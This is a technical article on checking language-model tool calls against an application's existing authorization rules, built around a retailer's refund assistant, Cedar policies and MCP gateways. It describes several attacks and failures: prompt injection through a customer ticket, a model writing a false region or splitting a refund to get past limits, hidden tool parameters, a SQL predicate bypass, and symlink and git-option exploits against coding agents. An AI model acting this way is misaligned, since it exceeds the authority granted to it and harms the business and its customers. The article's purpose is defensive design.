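# Checking privileged tool calls from language models against an application's own authorization rules

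## How models call tools and how applications authorize requests

A large language model is a program that produces text. By itself it cannot refund an order or change a customer's address. Developers give it such abilities by connecting it to tools, which are ordinary software functions. When the model writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names a function and its arguments, the application runs that function. Many tool calls, such as fetching the weather in Paris, need no permission. A *privileged call* needs permission because it reads protected data, changes state or acts outside the application, for instance by sending an email.

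Most applications that perform such operations had rules about them before anyone connected a language model. An order system, for example, restricts which employees may refund which orders, and checks this each time an employee presses the refund button. An application's *existing rules* are the rules it already applies to its users and its own code. In principle, the application can apply the same rules to a request that a model wrote, but the software that checks the request has to identify on whose behalf the model wrote it. A request can also satisfy every rule and still be one the user never wanted. Much of the relevant theory dates from the 1970s and 1980s, when engineers of shared computers had to deal with programs that had more authority than the people using them.

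### A support assistant with five tools

Consider a retailer whose support clerks work with an assistant, a language model connected to five tools:

- `read_ticket` returns the text of a customer's support request.
- `search_orders` finds orders in the retailer's records.
- `issue_refund` pays money back on an order.
- `update_contact` changes a customer's contact record.
- `send_email` sends a message.

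Three existing rules bind the clerks:

- **R1.** A clerk may refund orders of the clerk's own region, up to $500 per refund, within 90 days of the order.
- **R2.** Email may go only to the address on the customer's record.
- **R3.** A clerk may edit contact records in the clerk's region.

The clerk in this example is Dana, who works in the West region. We assume that clerks may read tickets and search orders. Rule R1 allows Dana to refund $80 on a West order from last month. It forbids the same refund on an East order, a $600 refund on a West order, and any refund on an order four months old.

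Vendors describe much the same situation. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* lists refunding lost orders among the things a tool might do. The Amazon Web Services post *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* discusses an online retailer's support agent that might exceed its refund limits or look up one customer's data during another customer's session.

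### From the model's output to running code

Suppose Dana asks the assistant to deal with a ticket about a broken kettle. The application sends the model Dana's message and a list of the five tools. Each entry gives the tool's name, a description in plain English and a schema, which formally specifies the tool's arguments and their types. The model can answer Dana in words or produce a tool call. In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a call has an identifier, the name of the tool and an object that holds the arguments. To refund the kettle, the model might produce a call to `issue_refund` with an order number and the amount 80.

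No money has moved at this point. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The application's code reads the call, runs the named function with those arguments, and adds the result to the conversation under the call's identifier. It then sends the whole conversation back to the model, which produces either another call or an answer for Dana. A refund usually takes several rounds. The model first calls `read_ticket` to get the customer's complaint, then `search_orders`, and calls `issue_refund` only after it has the order number. The model produces each call from a conversation that includes the earlier results, so the customer's words help determine what the assistant does next.

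A model that works through a task in this way is called an agent. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, call the code that performs the calls an interpreter, and stress that it is a regular, deterministic program. Authorization depends on this program because it sits between the model's text and any effect on the world, and can block a call.

The tool-calling loop does not itself check whether a call is authorized before the application runs it. OpenAI's sample code for a horoscope tool compares the name in the call with the name of the function, parses the arguments and runs the function. That is fine for a horoscope, but a developer who copied the pattern for `issue_refund` would have an assistant that refunds any amount on any order the model specified, unless the refund function had its own checks.

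A schema cannot replace an authorization check. OpenAI's strict mode ensures that a call fits its schema, and a schema can require the amount to be a number. It cannot establish that the order belongs to region West, because that depends on the retailer's records, or that the person asking is a West clerk. OpenAI's guide also advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows, which helps more. The guide's example is a refund function that takes no order number because the code supplies it. OpenAI recommends this to reduce the model's work, but it also improves security because the model cannot get those arguments wrong.

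Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and the application usually sees the result only after the call has run. A retailer cannot run its own check before those calls. This limit does not affect the support assistant, because the retailer's own code runs all five tools.

### The Model Context Protocol and gateways

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). MCP is a shared format in which a server program offers tools and a client program uses them for the model. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), part of the specification, defines two main messages. The client sends `tools/list` to ask which tools are available, and `tools/call` to send the server a tool's name and arguments. MCP's maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads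 of its main software kits when they announced the July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

A company with many clients and servers can route tool traffic through a gateway program, which is a natural place to check calls. In the July version, the tool's name now travels in an HTTP header, which the gateway can read without opening the request body. This makes it easy to do a crude check that allows or refuses calls by name. But the header for `issue_refund` is the same whether the refund is $80 or $8,000. To apply R1, the gateway has to read the arguments, or the server has to mark them for copying into headers, which the specification also permits.

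The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves most authorization to whoever runs the server. Its specification requires servers to implement proper access controls but doesn't prescribe any. MCP has its own optional authorization scheme, but it works at the level of the connection, governing a client's requests to a restricted server. The retailer must still decide whether Dana may refund this order.

A server may also tailor its list of tools to the caller's permissions. This choice of which tools to show a model is called *tool exposure*, and it is easy to mistake for authorization. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes tool availability, which determines what an agent can invoke, from authorization, which determines what it may do. Dana's assistant needs `issue_refund` on its list, but listing the tool does not determine which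 refunds are permissible.

### Principals, rules and decisions

When Dana logs in with a password, the application establishes who is making the request, which is called authentication. Authorization is the separate decision about whether Dana may perform the requested action. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) stress this distinction in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, published by the US standards institute NIST, since a system can be certain of someone's identity and still have good reason to refuse the request.

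An authorization request usually has four parts. The *principal* is the identity on whose authority the software judges the request, the *action* is the operation, the *resource* is the thing it affects, and the *context* is circumstances such as the time of day. In a refund request, the principal might be Dana, the action "refund" and the resource a particular order. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) standardizes these four parts and calls the principal the "subject". The answer to a successfully evaluated request is either allow or deny.

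When someone clicks a button on a web page, the principal is obviously that person. When the assistant makes a request, the principal could be Dana, the assistant itself, or the service account, which is the non-human identity the assistant's code uses to log in to the order system. Hu and colleagues rightly hold that every operation a computer performs must be on behalf of some person or organization with the authority to perform it, but a request that arrives under a service account does not identify that person or organization.

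Authorization is split between two pieces of software. The *policy engine*, which the standards call the policy decision point, takes a request and a set of rules and returns allow or deny. The *enforcement point*, or policy enforcement point, holds the request until the engine returns its decision. For a refund, the enforcement point could be in a gateway or directly in front of the refund function. Because the engine is separate, the retailer's website and its assistant can use the same engine and rules. However, the engine can't block an operation if the code runs it without checking with the engine first. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) is a draft that describes how MCP gateways and servers can query a policy engine before they run a tool.

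Authorization rules depend on different kinds of facts. A role-based rule depends on the principal's job. For example, only clerks may issue refunds. An attribute-based rule compares properties, such as the clerk's region with the order's region, or the order's date with today's. A relationship-based rule depends on a link between two particular things, such as a ticket and the clerk responsible for it. R1 and R3 combine a role with attributes. R2 depends on the link between a customer and an address, so the policy engine cannot apply it without information about which customer the email concerns.

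With roles alone, the retailer would need one role for West clerks, another for East clerks and more for every further distinction, a growth in roles that Hu and colleagues call "role explosion". No role assigned to Dana could express the 90-day limit, because the limit depends on the order.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

The standard principles for building such checks come from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975). They observed that security is a negative requirement, because a system has to prevent all unauthorized use. Proving that it does would require showing that its designers anticipated every possible threat. No method existed for excluding flaws from a large general-purpose system, so they offered eight design principles based on experience.

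*Least privilege* means that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. An assistant that only answers questions about delivery dates should not have access to `issue_refund`. *Complete mediation* means that the system must check every access to every object for authority. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, an online commentary, calls this the core of access control today. For the support assistant, this means checking every refund, including a second one in a conversation where the first passed. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted access to be denied unless a rule grants it. If the retailer forgets to write a rule, Dana gets a refusal and complains, whereas the opposite default would let through payments that might go unnoticed.

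Agents make the first two principles harder to follow. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent chooses its own plan and that two plans for the same goal can require different permissions, so nobody can confidently list the smallest sufficient set of permissions in advance. A single action may also affect several services, in which case complete mediation requires a check at each one.

Saltzer and Schroeder described a further difficulty in 1975. To answer the question "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?", one must check the list of people with access to file X, and also whether O'Hara may change that list, whether O'Hara may change who may change it, and so on.

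### Hardy's compiler

Complete mediation requires a check on every access but doesn't specify whose authority to check. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, lost its billing records because of this ambiguity. Tymshare kept a compiler, which translated source code into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about the use of language features in a file named (SYSX)STAT. The engineers gave it a license to write files anywhere in SYSX so that it could update that file.

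The billing records were in the same directory, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. A user learned the name and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a license for SYSX. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

The operating system did check the access, and its rules allowed the compiler to write the file. Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the user's and its own, and could not specify which one to use for a given write. Having the compiler reject every name in SYSX would turn away users with legitimate access to that directory, while rejecting only (SYSX)BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a system call that let a program select one of its two authorities, but some applications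 soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. A user who isn't allowed to write to the billing file has no such token to give the compiler.

A *confused deputy* is a program with legitimate authority that someone with less authority induces to misuse it. The support assistant could easily become one. Suppose its code logs in to the order system under a service account that may refund any order in any region. If the policy engine receives the service account as the principal, Dana can use the assistant to get a refund on an East order that would be denied through the refund button. To apply R1 correctly, the engine has to receive Dana as the principal. The Model Context Protocol specification gives similar advice about identifiers that a server issues, such as one for a shopping basket. Such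 an identifier "is a name, not a capability", and an authenticated server should check on every call whether the caller is authorized to use it.

The comparison with the compiler is imperfect because Hardy's user started the program he exploited, while part of the support assistant's input comes from a customer who never logs in to the retailer's system.

### The model as an untrusted client

Web developers have the server check whether a user may see the records in each request, because the user controls the browser and can make it send anything. The same caution suits a language model, for two reasons.

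The first is plain error. Adam and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and later asks it to publish the project on GitHub. The file contains a private key, so publishing the project leaks the key. They observed this with Claude 4.5 Haiku. No attacker was involved, and the user had asked for each step.

The second reason is *prompt injection*, in which text that a model reads causes it to follow the instructions of the text's author. A customer might describe the broken kettle in a ticket and then add that support staff should refund the customer's other orders too. When `read_ticket` returns this text, the model receives it in the same stream as Dana's request. As AWS notes, models do not reliably distinguish commands from data, since everything arrives as tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes.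 If the model complies, the customer is acting with Dana's authority. This is Hardy's problem with different parties, and naming Dana as the principal does not remove it.

AWS concludes that developers must treat the model as an "untrusted actor". Adam and colleagues make the same assumption but trust the user and the policy. Under this assumption, no security guarantee may depend on the model's output being right, whether or not the model is hostile. Telling the model in its prompt never to refund more than $500 may well make violations rarer, but a prompt injection or a plain mistake can still cause one, so code outside the model has to enforce the limit.

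AWS also argues that the check belongs in one central gateway, because checks scattered through the code of many tools are hard to audit. This is reasonable, but AWS sells such a gateway (with rules written in Cedar, a language for authorization policies), and the gateway protects only the traffic that passes through it. The reasons for checking outside the model apply wherever the retailer places the check.

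The application could instead ask Dana to confirm each call, and the MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to deny one. But confirmation becomes less effective as the main safeguard over time, because a clerk who approves dozens of refunds a day will soon approve them without reading. AWS and Adam and colleagues both warn of this fatigue. With Dana as the principal, a policy engine will deny any refund above $500 or outside region West that the injected ticket prompts, however many calls it checks. But if the ticket prompts a $300 refund on a recent West order, the engine will allow it even though Dana never meant to make it, because R1 permits it.

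## Turning a tool call into an authorization request

A policy engine cannot apply R1 to a tool call as the model wrote it, because the call contains a function name, an order number and an amount, while R1 concerns a clerk, the clerk's region, the order's region and the order's age. Other code has to supply the missing facts before the engine can decide, and the decision is only as reliable as the sources of those facts.

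### The four parts of the request

Order 1001, for example, is a West order for $180 that a customer placed 20 days ago. The model calls `issue_refund` with the arguments `order_id: 1001` and `amount: 180`, which would refund the order in full. The retailer's code checks the call against the tool's schema and then assembles an authorization request.

| Part | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
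| Principal | Dana, clerk, West | Dana's login and the staff directory |
| Action | `issue_refund` | The tool name in the call |
| Resource | Order 1001, West, 20 days old | The order database, searched by the number in the call |
| Context | Amount 180, today's date | The call's arguments and the server's clock |

If the engine denies the request, the code returns an error to the model as the result of the call. The model influences every row except the first, the principal. The principal has to come from Dana's login, because otherwise the model could set it to a supervisor.

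*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool call in seven parts: a chain of principals, the operation, its target, its arguments, the delegated scope, the session and the evidence of provenance. Most of these fit into the four-part request, with the arguments and session data in the context. Provenance is harder to fit because a tool call doesn't record which part of the conversation prompted it.

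### AgentCore Policy

AWS's gateway can build such requests automatically through the AgentCore Policy service. AWS launched the service at its re:Invent conference in 2025, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026).

AWS's *Policy Overview* describes how the gateway handles a refund request. The user's login produces a signed token containing details such as a user ID, username and role. The gateway makes the user ID the principal and attaches the other details to it as tags. The tool name becomes the action, and the arguments, an order number and an amount of 450, go into the context. The resource is the gateway itself, so the order being refunded appears only as a number among the arguments.

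This follows from how AgentCore defines the terms a policy may use. As AWS's *Schema constraints* explains, the service generates a Cedar schema from the gateway's list of tools. Each tool becomes an action, and each argument in the tool's description becomes a typed field. A JSON integer, for example, becomes Cedar's whole-number type. Generating the schema saves developers work and exposes any policy that refers to a nonexistent tool or argument. However, policy authors can't add their own types, so the retailer can't declare that orders exist and have regions. That information is in its database, and the schema comes only from the tool descriptions.

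If callers log in through AWS's own identity system instead of with a token, the principal has no tags. A policy can still match patterns in the caller's identifier, but it can't check a region tag.

AgentCore also uses its policies to decide which tools to show. When an agent requests the list of tools, no arguments exist yet, so the engine evaluates the policies with those values left open. According to AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, the gateway lists a tool if the policies could permit at least one call to it, and omits it otherwise. Dana's assistant would be shown `issue_refund` because she may issue some refunds, but a warehouse employee's assistant would not.

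Hiding a tool from a model shortens the list the model has to choose from and makes calls to the hidden tool rarer, but it doesn't rule out such calls. AWS argues that hiding tools removes a whole class of risk because a model can't attempt to call a tool it doesn't know exists, but a model can guess a plausible name or copy one from a ticket. The gateway's separate check on each call provides the protection, and it covers only tools. MCP servers can also offer prompts and readable resources, such as documents, and the gateway always allows requests for those. If the retailer published customer records as MCP resources, no AgentCore policy would apply to them.

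### How Cedar reaches a decision

Each Cedar policy either permits or forbids a set of requests. Its opening lines restrict the principal, the action and the resource, and a `when` clause can add conditions. The engine tests every policy against the request and allows the request only if at least one permit policy matches and no forbid policy does. If no policy matches, it denies the request, so an engine with no policies denies everything, as AWS's *Policy authoring guide* points out.

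Cedar's decision depends only on which policies match, not on their order. In many firewalls, the first matching rule wins, so moving a line can change who gets access. AWS used automated reasoning to prove that order doesn't matter in Cedar, that requests are denied by default, and that forbid policies override permit policies.

Cedar has no loops, and a policy can't store anything between requests. Evaluation therefore always finishes, usually in linear time. These restrictions also make it feasible to analyze policies mathematically before they are deployed.

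When a policy fails to evaluate, Cedar ignores it and decides based on the others. Suppose the retailer wrote one policy that permits refunds in general and another that forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. If an order record had no date, the forbid policy would fail, Cedar would skip it, and the refund would go through. If the 90-day test were instead a condition of the permit policy, the same error would make Cedar skip that policy and refuse Dana's refund. Validating policies against a schema catches many of these errors in advance, if the schema describes the data correctly. It's still safer to write a limit as a condition of the permit policy when the data might be incomplete.

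Open Policy Agent, another widely used open-source engine, leaves more of this to the policy author. Its language, Rego, has no built-in concepts of principal, action, resource, permit or forbid. A Rego policy takes any JSON document as input and computes any JSON value as output. An author who wants default deny has to write a line that sets the answer to false unless some rule makes it true, and has to write further logic if prohibitions should override permissions. Rego can iterate over collections and send web requests during evaluation, so a Rego version of R1 could fetch the order record itself. The decision would then depend on whether another server responds and what it returns, which makes the policy harder to analyze.

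### R1 as a Cedar policy

When an application runs Cedar itself, it can define its own types and give the engine the relevant records along with each request. With a type for clerks and a type for orders, R1 needs one policy:

```
permit (
  principal is Clerk,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  resource.region == principal.region &&
  context.input.amount <= 500 &&
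  context.system.now <= resource.placedAt.offset(duration("90d"))
};
```

The `when` clause compares the order's region with the clerk's, caps the amount (in whole dollars) and requires that no more than 90 days have passed since the customer placed the order. A small slip in these conditions can change the decision. In a similar example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the English version allows refunds of "$500 or less", but the code tests for amounts under 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500, which R1 allows.

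Now suppose that Dana's assistant asks for a full refund on each of four orders.

| Order | Same region? | At most $500? | Within 90 days? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1001: West, $180, 20 days | yes | yes | yes | allow |
| 1002: West, $620, 10 days | yes | no | yes | deny |
| 1003: East, $90, 5 days | no | yes | yes | deny |
| 1004: West, $240, 120 days | yes | yes | no | deny |

Each refused order fails a different condition, but the engine doesn't report which one. No permit policy matched any of the three orders, so Cedar returns an empty list of the policies that determined the outcome. AgentCore then tells the model that no policy applies to the request and that it was "denied by default", so the assistant can't tell Dana whether the order is too old or too expensive. If the retailer wrote each limit as a separate forbid policy, the engine could name the one that matched, but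 a forbid policy that fails with an error no longer blocks anything. The retailer could instead keep the limits in the permit policy and have the application work out an explanation for Dana afterwards.

After a refusal, a model may also split the refund into smaller requests. It might ask for $500 on order 1002 and then for the remaining $120. The engine would allow both, because R1 limits the size of a refund, whatever the order's price, and the policy has no information about earlier refunds. AgentCore now supports policies that depend on earlier calls in a session, using Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that AWS introduced. Every valid Cedar policy is also valid in Dogwood.

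### Facts the model supplies

The policy above reads the order's region from the order record. In AgentCore, where the resource is always the gateway, a developer might add a `region` argument to `issue_refund` and compare that with Dana's tag instead:

```
context.input.region == principal.getTag("region")
```

This policy gives the same four answers as the earlier one as long as the model reports every region correctly. If the model writes "West" in its call for order 1003, the policy compares West with West, the amount and date pass, and the retailer refunds $90 on an East order. Under the earlier policy, the region the model writes has no effect, because the application uses the order number to fetch the record. The record lists the region as East, so the engine denies the refund.

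This can happen without an attacker. A model given the information that Dana works in the West region may well fill in "West" without checking, and a model may try another value right after a call is refused. If there is an attacker, a sentence in the ticket mentioning a purchase at the West store could be enough.

AWS recognizes part of this distinction. It notes that the model can't hallucinate or manipulate a claim in a user's login token, whereas tool inputs come from the model, and concludes that policies can restrict those inputs to allowed values. However, one of its example policies forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date and reads that date from the tool's input. AWS writes that this policy will always deny a late refund, but that is true only if the date in the call is correct. If the model supplies the date and writes last week's instead, the policy won't block a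 late refund for order 1004.

The amount also comes from the model, but the policy can safely check it because the refund function pays that same amount. If the model writes 180, the policy checks 180 and the function pays $180. The refund function doesn't use the region, which only describes the order, so a wrong region can change the policy's decision without changing which order gets the refund. For each argument in a policy, a developer can therefore ask whether the tool acts on that value. If the argument only describes something, the application should look up the fact itself. The order number passes this test because it determines which order the tool refunds. The model may choose any order, provided that everything else about the order comes from the retailer's records.

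Zhou and Zhang give a general condition that covers this failure:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the credentials and checks that implement it. E is the set of effects those checks allow, α translates those effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. The condition is that the policy must permit every effect the checks allow. When the region comes from the tool call, the checks allow "a West clerk refunds an East order", which R1 doesn't permit. The condition therefore fails, even though the engine's decision was correct for the facts it received.

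### Looking facts up before the decision

Cedar can't fetch an order record during evaluation, so the lookup has to happen earlier. In AgentCore, developers can do it with an interceptor, a function they supply that runs on each request before the policy engine. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a walkthrough by AWS staff, uses one in an assistant for an insurance company. Users in the European Union may see summaries of claims but not individual claims. The interceptor identifies the user from the login token, looks up the user's location and adds it to the call's arguments as `geography`. A Cedar policy then forbids access to individual claims if the value is "EU".

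For the retailer, the interceptor would use the order number to fetch the record, then write the region and the order date into the arguments. It should overwrite any values already there. AgentCore generates its schema from the tool descriptions, so any field a policy mentions would presumably have to appear in one of them, where the model can see it and fill it in. If the interceptor added the region only when the field was empty, the authorization decision could still depend on a region the model supplied.

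Missing data is the other danger. In the insurance example, the lookup gives the location "UNKNOWN" to any user it doesn't find. The policies forbid certain requests when the location is "EU" or "RESTRICTED", and a general permit policy allows everything else, so a user marked "UNKNOWN" can query individual claims. A policy that permitted the query only for a list of known locations would have refused that user. The lookup is a simplified version of a real one, and a separate control on the database still limits which rows come back.

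### From an argument to a resource

An order number identifies one record, but many arguments identify their resources less directly. A call that reads a calendar from January 1 to February 15 touches 46 days of entries, and the engine needs a list of those days before it can compare them with what the user has allowed.

AC4A (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) is an access control framework for agents that makes each application responsible for turning tool calls into authorization requests. The application arranges its resources in a tree. A calendar might divide years into months and months into days, so permission to read 2026 covers every day in it. The application also supplies a *permission function*, which takes an operation's name and the call's actual arguments and returns the permissions the call needs. For a call that covers 46 days in January and February, the function could return a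 permission for each day or round up to both full months.

AC4A then compares the permissions the call needs with those the user has granted. For each granted permission in turn, it calls a second function from the application, the difference function, which returns the needed permissions that are still uncovered. If the call needs January and February and the user has granted January, February remains. The framework allows the call only if nothing remains after the last granted permission. When it refuses, it can show the user what was missing, which is more helpful than Cedar's empty list.

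The difference function may return more than the true remainder, which can cause unnecessary refusals, but it must never omit anything the granted permission fails to cover. Sharma and Grossman's safety condition is that the function never returns anything outside the original need. This isn't enough, because a function that always returned nothing would meet the condition and lead to every call being approved.

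The retailer could arrange its orders in a tree by region. The permission function would look up order 1003, find that it belongs to East, and return the required permission, which is to refund that order within East. Dana's permission for West orders wouldn't cover it. The tree suits the regional part of R1 well, but it suits the $500 and 90-day limits less well. A permission in AC4A consists only of a resource and a kind of action, so the retailer would have to model price bands and dates as resources. Cedar's conditions can express each limit in one line.

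AC4A enforces whatever requirement the permission function returns, without being able to verify it. If the function returns a requirement for January only, but the call also reads February, the framework enforces the wrong requirement. The sample calendar function in *AC4A* shows how easily this happens. It picks the action from words in the operation's name. Words such as "create" or "add" make the call a creation, "update" or "edit" make it a modification, and everything else counts as reading, so an operation named `delete_event` would need only permission to read. Sharma and Grossman demonstrate the framework on a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking. These demonstrations show that the enforcement works when the mappings are right, but not how often developers would get them right.

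### Acting on the same object

A correct lookup doesn't help if the tool then acts on a different order. Suppose `issue_refund` accepted a phrase such as "latest order of customer 77" instead of an order number. The authorization code resolves the phrase to order 1001 in West, and the engine allows the refund. Before the refund runs, the customer places a new order in East. If the refund function resolves the phrase again, it refunds the new order, which no policy approved.

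*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) traces many real exploits of coding agents to this gap between a name and the object it leads to. In one case, six coding assistants wrote to a symbolic link that looked like an ordinary file in the user's project. The link redirected the writes to a file in the user's home directory. The assistants had asked for approval, but their dialogs showed the link's name rather than its target.

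Commey's system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), runs the agent in an operating-system sandbox with no direct access to the project's files. The agent has to send each request to a separate program, the broker. To read a file, the broker first follows any links to find the file the operating system would open, records that file's identifying number, and checks the file against the policy. It then opens the file by walking down the path one directory at a time, refusing any links, and compares the opened file's number with the recorded one. If the numbers differ, the read fails. An attacker therefore can't get around the policy by replacing a directory with a link between the check and the read.

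For refunds, the authorization code resolves whatever the model wrote to a single order record and passes that record's permanent identifier to the refund function. The function never interprets the model's original text. If an order's region or date can change, the function should also confirm that the record hasn't changed since the engine checked it.

### Parameters outside the schema

All of this assumes that a call contains only the arguments listed in the tool's schema, but servers sometimes accept others. A refund function might have an old testing parameter, say `skip_limit`, that developers never described to the model. AgentCore builds its schema from the tool descriptions, so no policy could mention `skip_limit`, and the engine would evaluate a call the same way with or without it.

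In *HALLPERM*, Alam, Ahad and colleagues tested whether models submit such parameters without having seen them. They wrote six imaginary tools, five of which had risky hidden parameters. The file tool, for instance, would silently accept `delete` and `sudo`, and the messaging tool would accept `bcc`. Each task called for something the documented parameters couldn't do. They ran 16 models on four phrasings of each task, under two system prompts. One of the prompts told the model to try its best with the tool even if the capability it needed wasn't documented.

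The models submitted a risky hidden parameter in six of the 768 runs (0.78%). All six came from three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and two versions of Qwen2.5. The 13 other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, never did. The rate was lower under a stricter prompt that prohibited undocumented parameters, but six cases are too few for the difference to mean much.

Alam and colleagues give more weight to their finding that in about 66% of runs, the text accompanying the call claimed or implied an unsafe privilege, such as having escaped a sandbox. That matters for what users believe, but it has little bearing on authorization, because the policy engine receives the call without the accompanying text and some of the tasks had explicitly asked for the unsafe behavior.

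So models rarely invent dangerous parameters by themselves, at least for tools like these, which had no working software behind them. The study didn't test an attacker who knows the parameter's name and puts it in a ticket. The defense takes little work in either case. The enforcement point can reject any call with an argument that the schema doesn't list, and the retailer can delete `skip_limit` from the refund function.

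### Arguments that are programs

One of the imaginary tools in *HALLPERM* ran code. No model sent it a hidden parameter, which would have been unnecessary because the documented argument, `code`, could already contain any instruction. Identifying the requested resources from the call therefore does not work for this tool.

Suppose that `search_orders` accepted a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, and that the retailer wanted to restrict Dana to West orders. A policy might require the query to contain the condition `region = 'West'`. The model could then send this:

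```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE region = 'West' OR total > 0
```

The query contains the required text and returns almost every order in the company. Cedar can examine text only by matching it against a pattern with wildcards, and a better pattern wouldn't solve the problem, because a query can refer to stored views and functions whose names don't show which tables they use. To predict what data the query will access, the policy engine would need the database's definitions of those views and functions, and would end up duplicating much of the database's work.

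The database can apply the restriction itself as it executes the query. The insurance assistant that HKU SPACE AI Hub describes uses a tool called `text_to_sql` for questions that its fixed queries don't cover. The gateway's policies decide who may use the tool. A separate service, AWS Lake Formation, filters the rows and columns that come back, so even a very broad query returns only data that the caller's role may see. The filter would remove nothing if the tool logged in under an account with access to every row. The interceptor therefore exchanges the user's login token for temporary credentials that carry the restrictions of that user's role, and the query runs with those.

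Shell commands, the typed instructions that control an operating system, raise the same problem. Developers often give coding agents a list of approved commands, but even one that seems harmless can be dangerous. For example, `git show`, which displays a project's history, has an option that writes its output to a file. Commey describes an exploit in which an approved `git show` overwrote the project's git configuration, and the next routine `git diff` ran a program the attacker had specified. ZTAC refuses that option and more than a dozen others. Commey concludes that no check on arguments can make general interpreters such as Python safe, because the argument can be any program.

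Commey moves the check into the operating system. The broker translates its file rules into a sandbox profile and runs every program it starts inside that sandbox. The program can read and write the project's files within those rules, but it can't open network connections or start other programs. The operating system checks each file a Python script tries to open, whatever the script contains.

Commey tested the complete ZTAC system on 74 attacks, including replays of ten publicly disclosed incidents. Against a plain list of approved tools, 66 attacks succeeded. Adding a command sandbox like those in existing agents reduced that to 56. Against ZTAC, two succeeded, both by hiding a secret in traffic to a permitted address, and the system held 14 others for a person to review. Commey designed both the attacks and the defense, so ZTAC's margin might be smaller against attacks designed by someone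 else. ZTAC also disrupted some legitimate work, completing 43 of 46 operations but only four of seven longer workflows.

A sandbox or database filter also enforces rules only about the things it handles. An operating system controls files and network connections, but it doesn't represent refunds or clerks' regions. If Dana's assistant could run Python with network access, a short script could send 200 refund requests to the order system, while the gateway would receive a single tool call containing a block of code. R1 would still hold if the order system itself checked each request as it arrived, with Dana as the principal and the region and date from its own records.

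## What it means to apply the same rules

If the order system checks every refund with Dana as the principal, the assistant could be said to follow the same rules as the clerks. "The same rules" can mean three things, any one of which can hold while the other two fail. The retailer might use the *same text*, one written policy for both the refund button and the assistant. It might guarantee the *same decision*, so that Dana gets the same answer about a refund whichever way she requests it. Or it might have the *same enforcement point*, a single check in the software that requests from both the button and the assistant pass through.

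### Three senses of "same"

Suppose the retailer copies its Cedar policy for R1 into the assistant's gateway, and the gateway takes the order's region from the model's tool call. The button and the assistant now use the same policy text. But if Dana clicks the button to refund order 1003, the $90 East order, the refund is denied, while the same refund through the assistant goes ahead whenever the model writes "West" as the region.

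Alternatively, the order system might enforce R1 in a few lines of program code while the gateway enforces it in Cedar. If both implement R1 correctly, the two checks give the same result for every refund, even though they are written differently and run in different places. But when the retailer lowers the limit to $400, someone has to remember to change both, or the checks will give different results for some refunds.

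Both requests might also call the same refund function, which checks the policy engine before paying. If the engine has one rule set for clerks and an older, looser one for automated callers, the assistant can still get refunds approved that Dana can't, even though the enforcement point is the same.

The decision protects the retailer's money. A shared text makes it easier to keep decisions matching as the rules change, and a shared enforcement point makes the check harder to skip. The decisions don't have to match exactly. Dana loses some time if the assistant can't make a refund that she could make by hand, but if it can make one that she couldn't, she can use it to get around R1.

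### The containment condition

Zhou and Zhang's condition, α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧, works in one direction for the same reason. The approved policy must permit every effect that the implementation allows, but the implementation may block permitted effects, although doing so prevents some useful work.

Zhou and Zhang illustrate a violation with email. A user allows an assistant to send a summary, S, to Alice. The system correctly records this as a policy, so the set of permitted effects, ⟦P⟧, contains only "send S to Alice". But the system then issues a credential for the mail service that grants general permission to send mail. The service checks only that the credential is genuine, so it delivers whatever the assistant submits.

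Suppose the assistant sends S to Bob. The credential allows it, so this delivery is among the effects E(M(P)). The mapping α translates it into the policy's terms as "send S to Bob", which isn't in ⟦P⟧, so the condition fails. The policy was right, and the mail service checked the credential correctly. A stricter check of the credential wouldn't help, because the credential doesn't contain the recipient.

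The retailer could fail to enforce R2 in the same way if a credential for `send_email` allowed sending without restricting the recipient. Either the mail service has to check the recipient, or the gateway has to compare the recipient with the customer's record before forwarding the request.

Correctly writing down what someone permits and preserving those limits during execution are separate tasks. Reusing existing rules helps mainly with the first, because R1 to R3 are already in force. The retailer still has to preserve them through every credential and interface between the model and the refund.

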